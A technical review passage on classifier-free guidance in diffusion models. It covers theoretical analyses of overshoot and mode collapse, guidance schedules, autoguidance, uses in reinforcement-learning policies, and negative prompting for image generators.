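In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) study a case in which the tilted distribution does not depend on $\gamma$. Two equally common classes occupy separate intervals, one from $-\alpha_2$ to $-\alpha_1$ and the other from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$. Any clean point in the upper interval belongs to the upper class with probability 1, so raising that probability to a power leaves it unchanged. Yet as $\gamma$ grows, guided DDIM samples for the upper class pile up near $\alpha_2$, the end farthest from the other class.

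The pile-up comes from the noisy stages, when the classes still overlap. The extra push from guidance is

$$(\gamma-1)\,\frac{a_t}{\sigma_t^2}\;P(\text{other class} \mid x_t)\,(m_{\text{wanted}} - m_{\text{other}}),$$

where each $m$ is the average clean value that $x_t$ would have if it belonged to that class. The push fades only once the probability of the other class is small compared with $1/\gamma$. Under strong guidance, a sample therefore shoots past the wanted interval before the push dies away. The ordinary conditional score then pulls it back, but it arrives at the far edge with so little noise left that it can hardly move further in. If each class is a single point, as in the two-value data used earlier, there is no interior to miss and guidance does not change the result.

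Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the probability of a sample landing near the edge approaches 1 exponentially fast in $\gamma$. The constants in the proof are far too loose for practical use, since the guaranteed region lies above zero only when $\gamma - 1$ exceeds $e^{1024}$, but their simulations show the effect at ordinary guidance strengths. When the two classes were unit squares, samples gathered on the far side of the target square, and at high strengths their average path overshot and returned.

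If the classes have unbounded support, guided samples move outward without limit as the guidance strength $\gamma$ grows. For example, if the two classes are $N(1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$, a guided sample almost always exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma-1}$ when $\gamma$ is large. The peak of the tilted distribution moves out much more slowly, roughly as half the logarithm of $\gamma$.

Overshooting also makes errors in the score more harmful. Strongly guided samples pass through places where noisy training examples almost never fall, and a network's average error barely reflects its errors there. Chidambaram and colleagues show that however small the permitted average error is, there are data and a slightly wrong score for which strong enough guidance sends nearly every sample permanently outside the data's range. Together with Bradley and Nakkiran's twelve-cluster example, this worst case suggests that guidance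 can either hide a network's errors or amplify them, depending on whether it sends samples to places where the network is accurate.

The evidence from images is mixed. On MNIST digits, which are nearly separable, the average path overshot and came back, much as the theory predicts. For the ImageNet class "tiger", the average path did not overshoot even at $\gamma = 25$, perhaps because the classes are not separable along the single direction measured. Strong guidance did push more pixel values outside the valid colour range, which is a crude sign that samples were leaving the data.

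Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, prove two results for data in which each class is a single Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance. Guidance never lowers a sample's probability of having the requested label, provided the covariance is the identity and, with more than two classes, the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. For DDIM, guidance also never raises the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out it is. The condition on the centres matters because, with three clusters in a line, strong guidance toward the middle one can split it in two. The strength at which this happens depends on the size of the sampling steps.

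### A formula for magnification and collapse

In most of these examples, the condition picks out one simple part of a more complicated distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case. The conditional distribution is a mixture of several Gaussians, which could represent different poses or settings of a golden retriever, while the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian $N(\bar\mu, \Sigma)$. The mixture components all have covariance $\Sigma$, and their centres $\mu_k$ are equally far from $\bar\mu$, measured relative to $\Sigma$.

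No real condition could give exactly this pair. Images in general include the ones that fit the condition, so a condition that covers one image in a thousand can make any particular image at most a thousand times more probable. In this model, the ratio of conditional to unconditional probability has no upper limit. The single Gaussian therefore has to represent a crude learned prediction, and Pfrommer and colleagues justify it this way because unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones. The same set-up can describe autoguidance, which subtracts the prediction of a weaker model.

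The advantage of the model is that one can solve guided DDIM exactly, in four steps.

1. At each moment, the guided sample moves with velocity
$$\dot a_t\Bigl[\bar\mu + \gamma\sum_k w_k(x_t)\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)\Bigr],$$
where $\dot a_t$ is the rate at which the signal changes and $w_k$ is the probability that the noisy sample belongs to component $k$.

2. An unguided sampler would move in exactly this way if its target were a magnified mixture, with centres $\bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu)$ and covariance $\gamma\Sigma$. The weights $w_k$ stay the same because the factor $\gamma$ in the offsets cancels the one in the covariance.

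3. To produce the magnified mixture, the sampler would have to start from noise with covariance $\gamma\Sigma$. It actually starts from noise with covariance $\Sigma$, so the starting points lie too close to zero.

4. DDIM is deterministic, so this imbalance carries through to the finished samples. Their density is the magnified mixture multiplied by
$$W(x) = \gamma^{n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\lVert z(x)\rVert^2\right),$$
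where $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to $x$, measured relative to $\Sigma$, and $n$ is the number of dimensions.

Guidance thus magnifies each component's difference from the unconditional average and gives extra weight to outputs near the one generated from zero noise, where $W$ is largest. In one dimension, with components at −3 and 3 and variance 1, setting $\gamma = 3$ moves the centres of the magnified mixture to −9 and 9. The extra weight near zero then pulls samples inward, so the median of the upper half is about 8.1.

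In that symmetric example, each component keeps half of the samples. If the components are unequal, the zero-noise output falls within the larger one, and the larger one's share of the samples grows. For components at −3 and 3 that start with a 60:40 split, the formula gives about 69:31 at $\gamma = 4$ and 81:19 at $\gamma = 12$.

Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the guided flow never brings two samples closer together than their starting noises were, measured relative to $\Sigma$. The output therefore can't shrink to a point, however strong the guidance. This result limits the loss of spread but doesn't guarantee that every component survives. In the 60:40 example, the smaller component's share keeps falling toward zero as $\gamma$ grows.

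### Tests on image models

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in the newer text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, and in two ImageNet models they trained themselves. For each of four prompts or four classes, they generated 10,000 images at every guidance strength, using the same starting noises each time. They sorted the unguided images ($\gamma = 1$) into clusters and followed these clusters as $\gamma$ rose to 12.

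Each cluster moved outward along the line from the unconditional average to its position at $\gamma = 12$, while projections onto random directions showed no net shift. This is consistent with magnification but is a weak test, because a line drawn to a cluster's final position will show movement whatever the cause. The clusters' shape is better evidence, because strong guidance gave them a longer tail on the inner side, which the factor $W$ predicts and magnification alone would not produce.

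The prediction about zero noise was harder to test because training never includes an all-zero input, and some networks turn one into flat or striped images. Pfrommer and colleagues instead removed the lowest 75% of spatial frequencies along each axis of ordinary starting noise. This deletes the coarse pattern that sets an image's layout but keeps the fine grain present in the network's training inputs.

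They then used FLUX-Klein-9B to test whether the resulting image predicts which outcome a prompt will collapse toward. Each prompt allowed two outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each of five guidance strengths from 1 to 12, and a vision-language model labelled the results. On the prompts they highlight, the outcome seen in the near-zero-noise image became more common as guidance increased, but the other outcome did not disappear.

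The main figure shows that the collapse can go in the predicted direction, but a typical prompt may show much less of it because of how the prompts were selected. Of 54 candidates, 29 produced both outcomes often enough to be useful. A prompt had a predicted outcome only if all eight of its near-zero-noise images agreed. The figure shows the five prompts with the largest increases among those that began with less than 60% of their images in the predicted outcome.

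### Where the accounts differ

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give a formula for guided DDIM that requires no particular shape for either distribution. The density of the finished samples is proportional to

$$p(x \mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{2}\int g_t^2\,\bigl\lVert \nabla\log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla\log p_t(x_t)\bigr\rVert^2\,dt\right),$$

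where the integral follows the path that ends at $x$, and $g_t^2$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The first part is the tilted distribution. The exponential is a penalty on outputs whose paths pass through regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree.

In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, the penalty is $\exp[-(2^\gamma - \gamma - 1)x^2/4]$. Multiplying it by the tilted density gives variance $2^{1-\gamma}$, which matches the earlier result. The penalty and the tilting contribute equally to the final precision at $\gamma = 3$, but the penalty accounts for about 95% of it at $\gamma = 7.5$.

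Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced around a circle, with a condition that doubled the probability of four neighbouring points. The tilted distribution gives those four equal probability at any $\gamma$, but guided DDIM sampled them unevenly. The rarest of the four appeared 0.665 times as often as the most common at $\gamma = 3$, and 0.099 times as often at $\gamma = 9$. The two at the ends of the group, next to the disfavoured points, nearly vanished. The formula predicted the overall shares to within about 2%.

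The formula assumes exact scores and stops at a small positive noise level, because the score can become infinite at zero noise. It also covers Pfrommer and colleagues' model, since the distribution that guidance subtracts need not be the true unconditional one. Because the formula is more general, evaluating its penalty usually requires tracing the sampling paths, whereas which features grow and which outputs become more likely can be seen directly in the narrower model.

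Zhao and Schwing observed paths bending away from class boundaries in small trained networks, so their description doesn't assume exact scores. It fits the two intervals, where samples end up as far as possible from the other class, and the circle, where the points bordering the disfavoured group disappear. It does not by itself predict how far samples will move or in what proportions.

Zhao and Schwing also question the derivation of classifier guidance, which assumes that the noise added to an image doesn't depend on its label. In one-dimensional tests, they found that a conditional model and an unconditional model guided by a classifier gave different samples from the same starting noise, even at $\gamma = 1$. But standard training adds noise the same way for every label, so the assumption holds. The difference in samples more likely comes from errors in the trained networks, which the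 exact theories leave out.

The exact solutions disagree most about spread. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, guided DDIM shrinks the variance exponentially as $\gamma$ grows. In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, the variance never falls below that of a single component. The first result assumes that the unconditional distribution is wider than the conditional one, and the second that it is no wider than one component. Pfrommer and colleagues concede that equal widths are unrealistic and that they would expect the unconditional distribution to be much wider. Their formula is therefore a better guide to which features and outcomes guidance favours than to how much variety remains among images of the same kind.

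## Choosing the strength and timing of guidance

People who run guided samplers usually choose the guidance strength by trying several values and looking at the results. The best value depends on when guidance acts during generation and which reference prediction it subtracts. Changing either can allow much stronger guidance before image quality drops.

### Signs of too much guidance

Weak guidance tends to give varied but fuzzy images. As the strength rises, details become crisper, colours oversaturate, layouts become simpler, and different starting noises begin to produce the same composition. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, describe the images as eventually converging on a handful of "template images" per prompt. Noticing this repetition requires comparing several images generated from the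 same prompt, whereas oversaturation is visible in a single image.

Jiang and Ma measured several of these signs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 COCO prompts and eight DDIM steps. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images among 16 made from one prompt.

| $\gamma$ | Saturation | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Diversity |
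|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.50 | 74.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 0.26 | −0.10 | 67.7 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 0.32 | −0.03 | 68.7 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 0.38 | −0.06 | 71.6 | 5.3 |
| 23 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 82.3 | 5.7 |

FID is best at a guidance strength of 7 and ImageReward at 11, while saturation passes that of real photographs (0.33) between 11 and 15. The diversity score rises again at the highest strengths in the table because distorted colours and broken structures make the images differ from one another, as Jiang and Ma warn, so an increase there is a sign of worse images. These runs used only eight steps, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to longer runs.

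### Guiding with a weaker model

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary guidance mixes two effects. It moves samples closer to the condition, and it removes outliers, the malformed images from regions the network learned badly.

The second effect arises because the unconditional prediction is worse than the conditional one, as well as less specific. It has to cover every class, and it usually gets only a small share of the training. EDM2-S, an ImageNet model at 512 by 512 pixels, has an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them.

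Training heavily penalises a model that gives too little probability to any training example. A network of limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely, and a worse network spreads it even more widely. The ratio of the better model's density to the worse model's falls with distance from the real data. The guidance difference is the gradient of this ratio, so following it brings a stray sample back. On two-dimensional data shaped like a branching tree, ordinary guidance at $\gamma = 4$ removed the outliers, but it also emptied whole branches.

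Karras and colleagues isolate the second effect with a method they call autoguidance. The reference prediction comes from a weaker version of the same model, which receives the same condition:

$$\hat\epsilon_\gamma = \hat\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(x_t, c) + \gamma\,\bigl[\hat\epsilon_{\text{strong}}(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(x_t, c)\bigr].$$

Both networks are trained to model the same distribution, so the difference between them reflects quality rather than the condition. For EDM2-S, the weak model was one size smaller and received one-sixteenth as much training at 512 pixels and one-eighth as much at 64 pixels. The table lists the best FID that Karras and colleagues report for each method.

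| Model and image size | No guidance | Ordinary guidance | Ordinary guidance, middle noise levels only | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, 64 | 1.58 | 1.48 | – | 1.01 |

The scores of 1.25 and 1.01 were records in 2024. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reached 1.13 at 512 pixels. At 64 pixels, *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) reached 0.99 on EDM2-S with internal guidance. This method takes the weak prediction from an intermediate layer of the same network.

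Autoguidance also works on unconditional models, where ordinary guidance can't be used because it needs both a conditional and an unconditional prediction. It lowered the FID of the unconditional EDM2-S from 11.67 to 3.86. Training the weak model added 3.6% to the training compute of EDM2-S and about 11% to that of EDM2-XXL. The bigger obstacle is that developers of large image generators rarely release early snapshots of smaller versions, which could serve as the weak model.

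The two kinds of guidance can be combined, which gives separate control over how well an image matches the prompt and over its quality. Karras and colleagues tried this on DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model, with a prompt for a blue jay on a basket of macarons. Ordinary guidance improved the picture but pushed its style and layout toward a standard depiction, while autoguidance kept more of the original complexity. It therefore makes sense to raise ordinary guidance when images don't match the prompt, and autoguidance when they match it but look malformed.

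*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that autoguidance still causes oversaturation above a strength of about 2, and traces this to one part of the guidance term. Guidance takes the strong model's clean estimate and adds $\gamma - 1$ times its difference from the weak model's estimate. At each position in the image, part of that difference is parallel to the strong model's estimate, so it only scales that estimate. This part accounted for 50–60% of the difference's size, and its effect grows with $\gamma$.

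Adaptive projected guidance, an earlier method, shrinks the parallel part of ordinary guidance. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026), which proposes a competing method, finds that at a strength of 15, ordinary guidance gives Stable Diffusion XL images oversaturated colours and harsh textures, while adaptive projected guidance makes them hazy.

### When a weaker model helps

Autoguidance works only if the two models err in compatible ways. Suppose the strong model's prediction is off by $e$ and the weak model's by $2e$, in the same direction. At $\gamma = 2$, the combined error is $2e + 2(e - 2e) = 0$. If the weak model's error is in an unrelated direction, guidance adds a new error without removing the old one.

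Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging copies of EDM2-S in controlled ways. With dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, the FID was 4.98 at a 5% rate and 15.00 at 10%. Guiding the 5% copy with the 10% copy gave 2.55, nearly the same as the undamaged model's 2.56. Adding noise to the inputs gave a similar result. Those copies had FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73, and guiding the first with the second gave 2.56, with the best guidance strength at exactly 2. When one copy had dropout and the other had input noise, guidance did not help at any strength.

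The test shows that guidance can undo damage that both models share, but an intact model has no dropout damage to undo. Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, used an undamaged EDM2-S as the strong model and the same network with 10% dropout as the weak one. The FID was 2.57, no better than without guidance. FD-DINOv2, a similar distance that uses features from a newer image network, worsened from 68.6 to 90.1. The method requires a second pass at every step, though Gu and Hou call it a zero-cost baseline. Karras and colleagues had also found that artificially damaging a model did not produce a useful guide for an intact one.

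*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) turns compatibility into a ratio, the share of the strong model's error that the weak model repeats. With $e_1$ for the strong model's error and $e_0$ for the weak model's, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_0 \cdot e_1]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert e_1 \rVert^2]}.$$

Expanding the squared error of the guided prediction shows that a small amount of guidance lowers it only if $\kappa > 1$, so the weak model must make the same error as the strong model, but to a greater degree. Measuring $\kappa$ requires the ideal prediction, which is unavailable. The paper instead uses the prediction of a model with about four times as many parameters as the strong one, but this larger model's errors pull the estimate of $\kappa$ toward 1.

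Another way to get a weak prediction is to give the network the wrong noise level. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guidance*, run the same model twice on one noisy image, the second time as if the image were noisier than it is. A variant reuses the prediction from the previous step, so it needs no extra pass. Both versions improved FID and model-predicted human preference on recent text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a two-dimensional test, moderate guidance strengths removed samples that lay outside the data distribution, but very high strengths pushed samples away from it.

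### Guiding only at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that ordinary guidance is harmful at high noise levels, useful in the middle and mostly unnecessary at low ones. They therefore set $\gamma$ above 1 only within a range of noise levels and use the plain conditional prediction elsewhere.

They illustrate the harm with one-dimensional data and exact scores. The condition allows two clusters of outcomes, and applying guidance at $\gamma = 6$ throughout sampling almost eliminates one. The early steps push samples far outside the region where noisy data lie, much like the overshooting that theory predicts. Switching guidance off at high noise restores both clusters, and switching it off at low noise changes little.

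On EDM2-XXL, the best FID fell from 1.81 with constant guidance to 1.40 with guidance in 6 of the 32 steps. The best guidance strength rose from 1.2 to 2.0, because stronger guidance did less damage when confined to the middle steps. Sampling also took less compute, because the other 26 steps no longer needed the second prediction. On DiT-XL/2, FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40 with guidance in 75 of the 250 steps. Most of the gain came from higher recall, with little change in precision.

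The best range depends on what one measures. For EDM2-XXL, FID favoured noise with a standard deviation between 0.19 and 1.61, while FD-DINOv2 favoured 0.60 to 5.00 and a strength of 2.9. Both came from an exhaustive search, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest a quicker one:

1. Guide all the way down to zero noise and find the best upper limit.
2. Keep that limit and raise the lower one until quality begins to suffer.
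3. Use about 5,000 images per setting for the first pass instead of the usual 50,000.

Halving or doubling the number of sampling steps did not change the best guidance range for EDM2-S. Testing guidance one step at a time consistently underestimated its harm, apparently because the damage builds up over several consecutive steps.

### Schedules that vary the strength

A schedule can also change the strength gradually. Jiang and Ma derive theirs from the penalty in their formula for guided DDIM, which weights the disagreement between the two scores by the noising rate $g_t^2$. In a standard noise schedule this rate is about 200 times larger at the noisy end, so a constant $\gamma$ acts mostly there. They replace it with

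$$\gamma_t = 1 + C(\gamma - 1)\,\frac{a_t\,\sigma_t^2}{g_t^2},$$

where $C$ keeps the average strength the same. Dividing by $g_t^2$ evens out the weighting. The factor $a_t$ reduces guidance when the sample is almost pure noise, and $\sigma_t^2$ reduces it near the end, where small network errors become large errors in the score. The result peaks at middle noise levels.

In the ten-point example, a simplified version of the schedule kept all four favoured points well represented. At $\gamma = 9$, the rarest appeared 0.81 times as often as the most common, compared with 0.10 under constant guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the benefit depended on guidance strength. At $\gamma = 23$, the schedule cut saturation from 0.47 to 0.33 and FID from 82.3 to 74.5. At $\gamma = 7$, FID and ImageReward barely changed, while diversity rose modestly from 5.4 to 5.7.

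Interval guidance did badly in the same experiment, with an FID of 110.9 at $\gamma = 23$. But Jiang and Ma used a wide fixed range and raised the strength inside it to almost 38 to keep the average at 23. The result is therefore weak evidence of how interval guidance performs when the range and strength are chosen together.

In *C²FG*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a guidance strength that grows exponentially as the noise falls. They prove an upper limit on the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, show that this limit rises as the noise falls, and make the strength follow it. The argument is loose, because the guidance term already contains that difference and grows with it even at a constant strength, but the results are good. On DiT-XL/2 at 256 pixels, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 during generation gave an FID of 2.07, compared with 2.29 at a constant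 1.5. On SiT-XL/2 with REPA, a stronger model, FID improved from 1.80 to 1.51.

Most of that gain probably comes from weakening guidance in the early steps. Interval guidance alone brought the SiT model's score to 1.42, and adding the schedule of Gao and colleagues lowered it only to 1.41. The guidance strength varied by just 3% when the two were combined.

Early guidance can also change what a picture contains. In one example from *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), weaker early guidance left a region unformed, later steps erased it, and the final picture had four cups. Since the right strength may differ between prompts and samples, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, train a small network to choose it from the noise level, the prompt and the current noisy image. The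 training signal comes from a second network, which learns to tell guided samples from real images with the same amount of noise. Pokle and colleagues report better results than hand-made schedules on text-to-image benchmarks.

### Choosing the starting noise

Some of the lost diversity can be recovered before generation begins. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, look for starting noises on which guidance pulls less strongly. They measure the pull as the distance between the clean images that the network predicts with and without the condition:

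$$U(x_T, c) = \lVert \hat x_0(x_T, c) - \hat x_0(x_T, \varnothing) \rVert.$$

Across 1,000 prompts, those with a higher average $U$ tended to give less varied images, with a rank correlation of −0.4. Li and colleagues therefore draw the starting noise from a distribution proportional to $e^{-\tau U}$ times the usual Gaussian, where $\tau$ sets how strongly to avoid high values of $U$. One step of Langevin dynamics approximates this by moving the noise down the slope of $U$, pulling it slightly toward zero and adding fresh randomness. Without the randomness and the pull, repeated steps move the noise away from the kind the network was trained on.

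The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Recall rose from 0.503 to 0.569, precision fell from 0.833 to 0.825, and each image took about 3% longer to generate. For the prompt "Van Gogh painting", the usual sampler kept producing near-copies of *The Starry Night*, and the new starting noises introduced other compositions.

Interval guidance, which applies guidance only at middle noise levels, had a recall of 0.564, almost as high as choosing the noise, and a better FID (15.5 compared with 16.2). Using both gave a recall of 0.576, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing the noise therefore adds little for someone who already uses interval guidance.

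### How much guidance current models need

The best recent ImageNet models depend less on guidance than their predecessors did. *SWIFT* (2026) collects published FIDs at 256 pixels. Guidance cut DiT-XL/2's FID by about three quarters, but it lowered the later LightningDiT's only from 2.17 to 1.35. The model in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* has an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. The trend has exceptions, such as the model in *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026), which works directly on pixels and still needs guidance to lower its FID from 3.69 to 1.43.

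The best amount of guidance seems to depend on a model's size and training time. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) compares three sizes of one model and finds the best FID at strengths of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.2, from smallest to largest. The highest strength tested was 3.0, so the smallest model might do better with even more. In *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), adding ordinary guidance to internal guidance helped models trained for 80 epochs (passes through the data), but did not further improve FID for one trained for 180.

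The effect of guidance also depends on how the model represents images. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) trained models to generate several kinds of representation. With features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, guidance only made FID worse. Guidance improved FID from 28.0 to 12.7 with features from MAE, another such network, and from 43.6 to 8.7 with raw pixels.

None of these comparisons isolates the unconditional prediction. If Karras and colleagues are right, improving that prediction alone would make ordinary guidance less effective at removing outliers, and so reduce its benefit to image quality. Improving the conditional prediction would leave fewer outliers to remove. FID on ImageNet is also a poor measure of how closely an image follows a long prompt, and making images follow their prompts more closely is a separate reason to guide a text-to-image model.

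Distillation can keep the benefit of guidance without the second pass. Black Forest Labs used it for FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model that takes the guidance strength as an input and makes one prediction per step. Distilled students can outperform their guided teachers. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) describes a student that reaches this FID in a few steps, with no guidance at run time. Its teacher, SiT-XL/2 with REPA, scores 5.90 without guidance and 1.42 with it. The student was also trained against a network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones, so its quality doesn't come only from copying a guided teacher.

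### When the output is an action

Diffusion models can also generate actions for a robot or a simulated agent. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that guidance strength can control how far a policy improves on the behaviour in its training data.

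Let $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ be the policy that produced the data. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ is expected to bring in situation $s$ than the policy's average action. Frans and colleagues consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\gamma(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, f(A(s,a))^\gamma.$$

If $f$ is never negative and never decreases as the advantage grows, the new policy provably does at least as well as the old one. If $f$ is proportional to the probability that an action counts as "good", the new policy is the tilted distribution for the condition "good", and classifier-free guidance can target this distribution.

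For $f = e^A$, the formula also solves the standard reinforcement learning problem of maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the old policy. The solution has $\gamma = 1/\beta$, so stronger guidance corresponds to a weaker penalty for departing from the data. Other methods usually fix $\beta$ before training and retrain for each value. With guidance, one can try several strengths on the same trained network.

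In one set of experiments, Frans and colleagues labelled an action good if its estimated advantage was zero or more. The function $f$ is then either 0 or 1, so raising it to the power $\gamma$ changes nothing and the ideal policy is the same at every guidance strength. Changing $\gamma$ still improved performance. Their theory can't explain this because it assumes exact sampling from the tilted distribution. In guided image samplers, however, changing the strength also shifts the samples when the tilted distribution stays fixed.

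Other experiments used a goal as the condition and needed no estimate of reward. Ordinary conditional sampling imitates actions that led to the goal in the data, and a guidance strength of 3 exaggerates what distinguishes those actions from the others. With the stronger guidance, success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a task of moving a cube using camera images. In a maze with teleporters, success fell from 46% to 41%, though that is within the variation between runs. All the tests were in simulation.

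The threshold for too much guidance is different when the goal is reward. For images, losing variety is a drawback in itself, but a user may want a policy that always picks the same good action. However, a policy's actions affect which situations it meets next, so strong guidance can lead it into situations that the data barely cover, where its predictions and the advantage estimates are unreliable. The usual guarantees of improvement hold only while the new policy stays close to the old one, and Frans and colleagues found that performance rose with guidance only up to a point.

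*Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024) generates whole sequences of situations and actions, steering them toward a target policy. Too much guidance produces sequences that break the rules of the environment, and reducing its strength in the later denoising steps made these errors smaller. For images, guidance does the most harm in the early steps, so a schedule that works for images may be a poor choice for actions.

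## Keeping something out of the output

Telling an image model in the prompt to leave something out often fails. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s with a cane and without a moustache, which almost always produces a man with a moustache. The paper attributes this to the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the diffusion model, because common encoders handle negation poorly.

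Newer models still have the problem. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pairs of prompts in which one asks for something, such as an ambulance on a rural road, and the other excludes it. Human raters judged 300 pairs from each of two recent models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. They saw the excluded content in 87.3% of the images that should have left it out. In 0.5% of pairs, the content appeared when the prompt excluded it but not when the prompt asked for it. The raters often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

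*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, and nine did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, accuracy fell from 85.0% on prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% on prompts like "a non-red cup". For 41.5% of all the statements the models got wrong, the image showed exactly what the prompt forbade. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation raised its accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so swapping the encoder is not enough.

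### Negative prompts

A negative prompt avoids the word "without". The user writes the unwanted content, such as "a moustache", in a separate field, and the sampler subtracts the prediction for that text. With $c$ for the prompt and $n$ for the negative prompt, the standard rule is

$$\hat\epsilon_\gamma = \hat\epsilon(x_t, n) + \gamma\,\bigl[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, n)\bigr].$$

Negative prompting is classifier-free guidance with the negative prompt in place of the blank prompt. The negative prompt's prediction is now both the reference, which the formula subtracts, and the anchor, to which the formula adds the guidance difference.

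Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, consider a different rule better founded. It keeps the unconditional prediction as the anchor:

$$\hat\epsilon_\gamma = \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\bigl[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, n)\bigr].$$

This version needs three predictions per step. Practitioners found that the two-prediction rule gave similar results at a slightly different guidance strength, and it became the default because it takes less compute. The results are probably similar because the two rules differ only by $\hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,n)$ at any strength, and at $\gamma = 7.5$ this term is usually small next to 7.5 times the guidance difference.

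People also use negative prompts to improve overall image quality. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that negative prompts such as "worst quality" and "bad anatomy" raised the average human-preference score of PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, from 29.07 to 30.42. This use resembles autoguidance, since it steers away from a worse version of the same picture.

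### Reversing a sign is not the same as "not"

The simplest form of negative guidance has no positive prompt. It starts from the unconditional prediction and reverses the usual push toward $c$, which now stands for the unwanted condition:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\hat\epsilon(x_t, c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

This is ordinary guidance with $\gamma = -\eta$, and it suggests a distribution proportional to $p(x)/p(c \mid x)^\eta$. If $c$ is "a moustache", correctly excluding moustaches would leave the relative probabilities of all clean-shaven portraits unchanged. Dividing by $p(c \mid x)^\eta$ instead gives a portrait more weight the less it resembles one with a moustache, even among clean-shaven portraits.

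Desai and Vasconcelos deliberately reversed guidance to find out what a model treats as the opposite of a prompt. When the prompt described a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, wearing a ring, Stable Diffusion with reversed guidance produced a white house with a garage and a lawn. Using a description of the house as the negative prompt improved the picture of the woman, even though a house is not an obvious thing to exclude from it.

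A calculation with two Gaussians shows how far division can move a distribution. Suppose that the wanted outputs follow $N(0,1)$ and the unwanted ones follow $N(2,1)$, where the second number is the variance. The two overlap, so a sensible result would be $N(0,1)$ with less probability on the right. Dividing by the unwanted density raised to a power $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{N(0,1)}{N(2,1)^\alpha} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{\alpha(x-2)^2}{2}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\alpha)x^2}{2} - 2\alpha x\right).$$

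For $\alpha$ below 1, this is a Gaussian with mean $-2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and variance $1/(1-\alpha)$.

| $\alpha$ | Result of the division |
|---|---|
| 0 | $N(0, 1)$ |
| 0.5 | $N(-2, 2)$ |
| 0.9 | $N(-18, 10)$ |
| 1 | No distribution |

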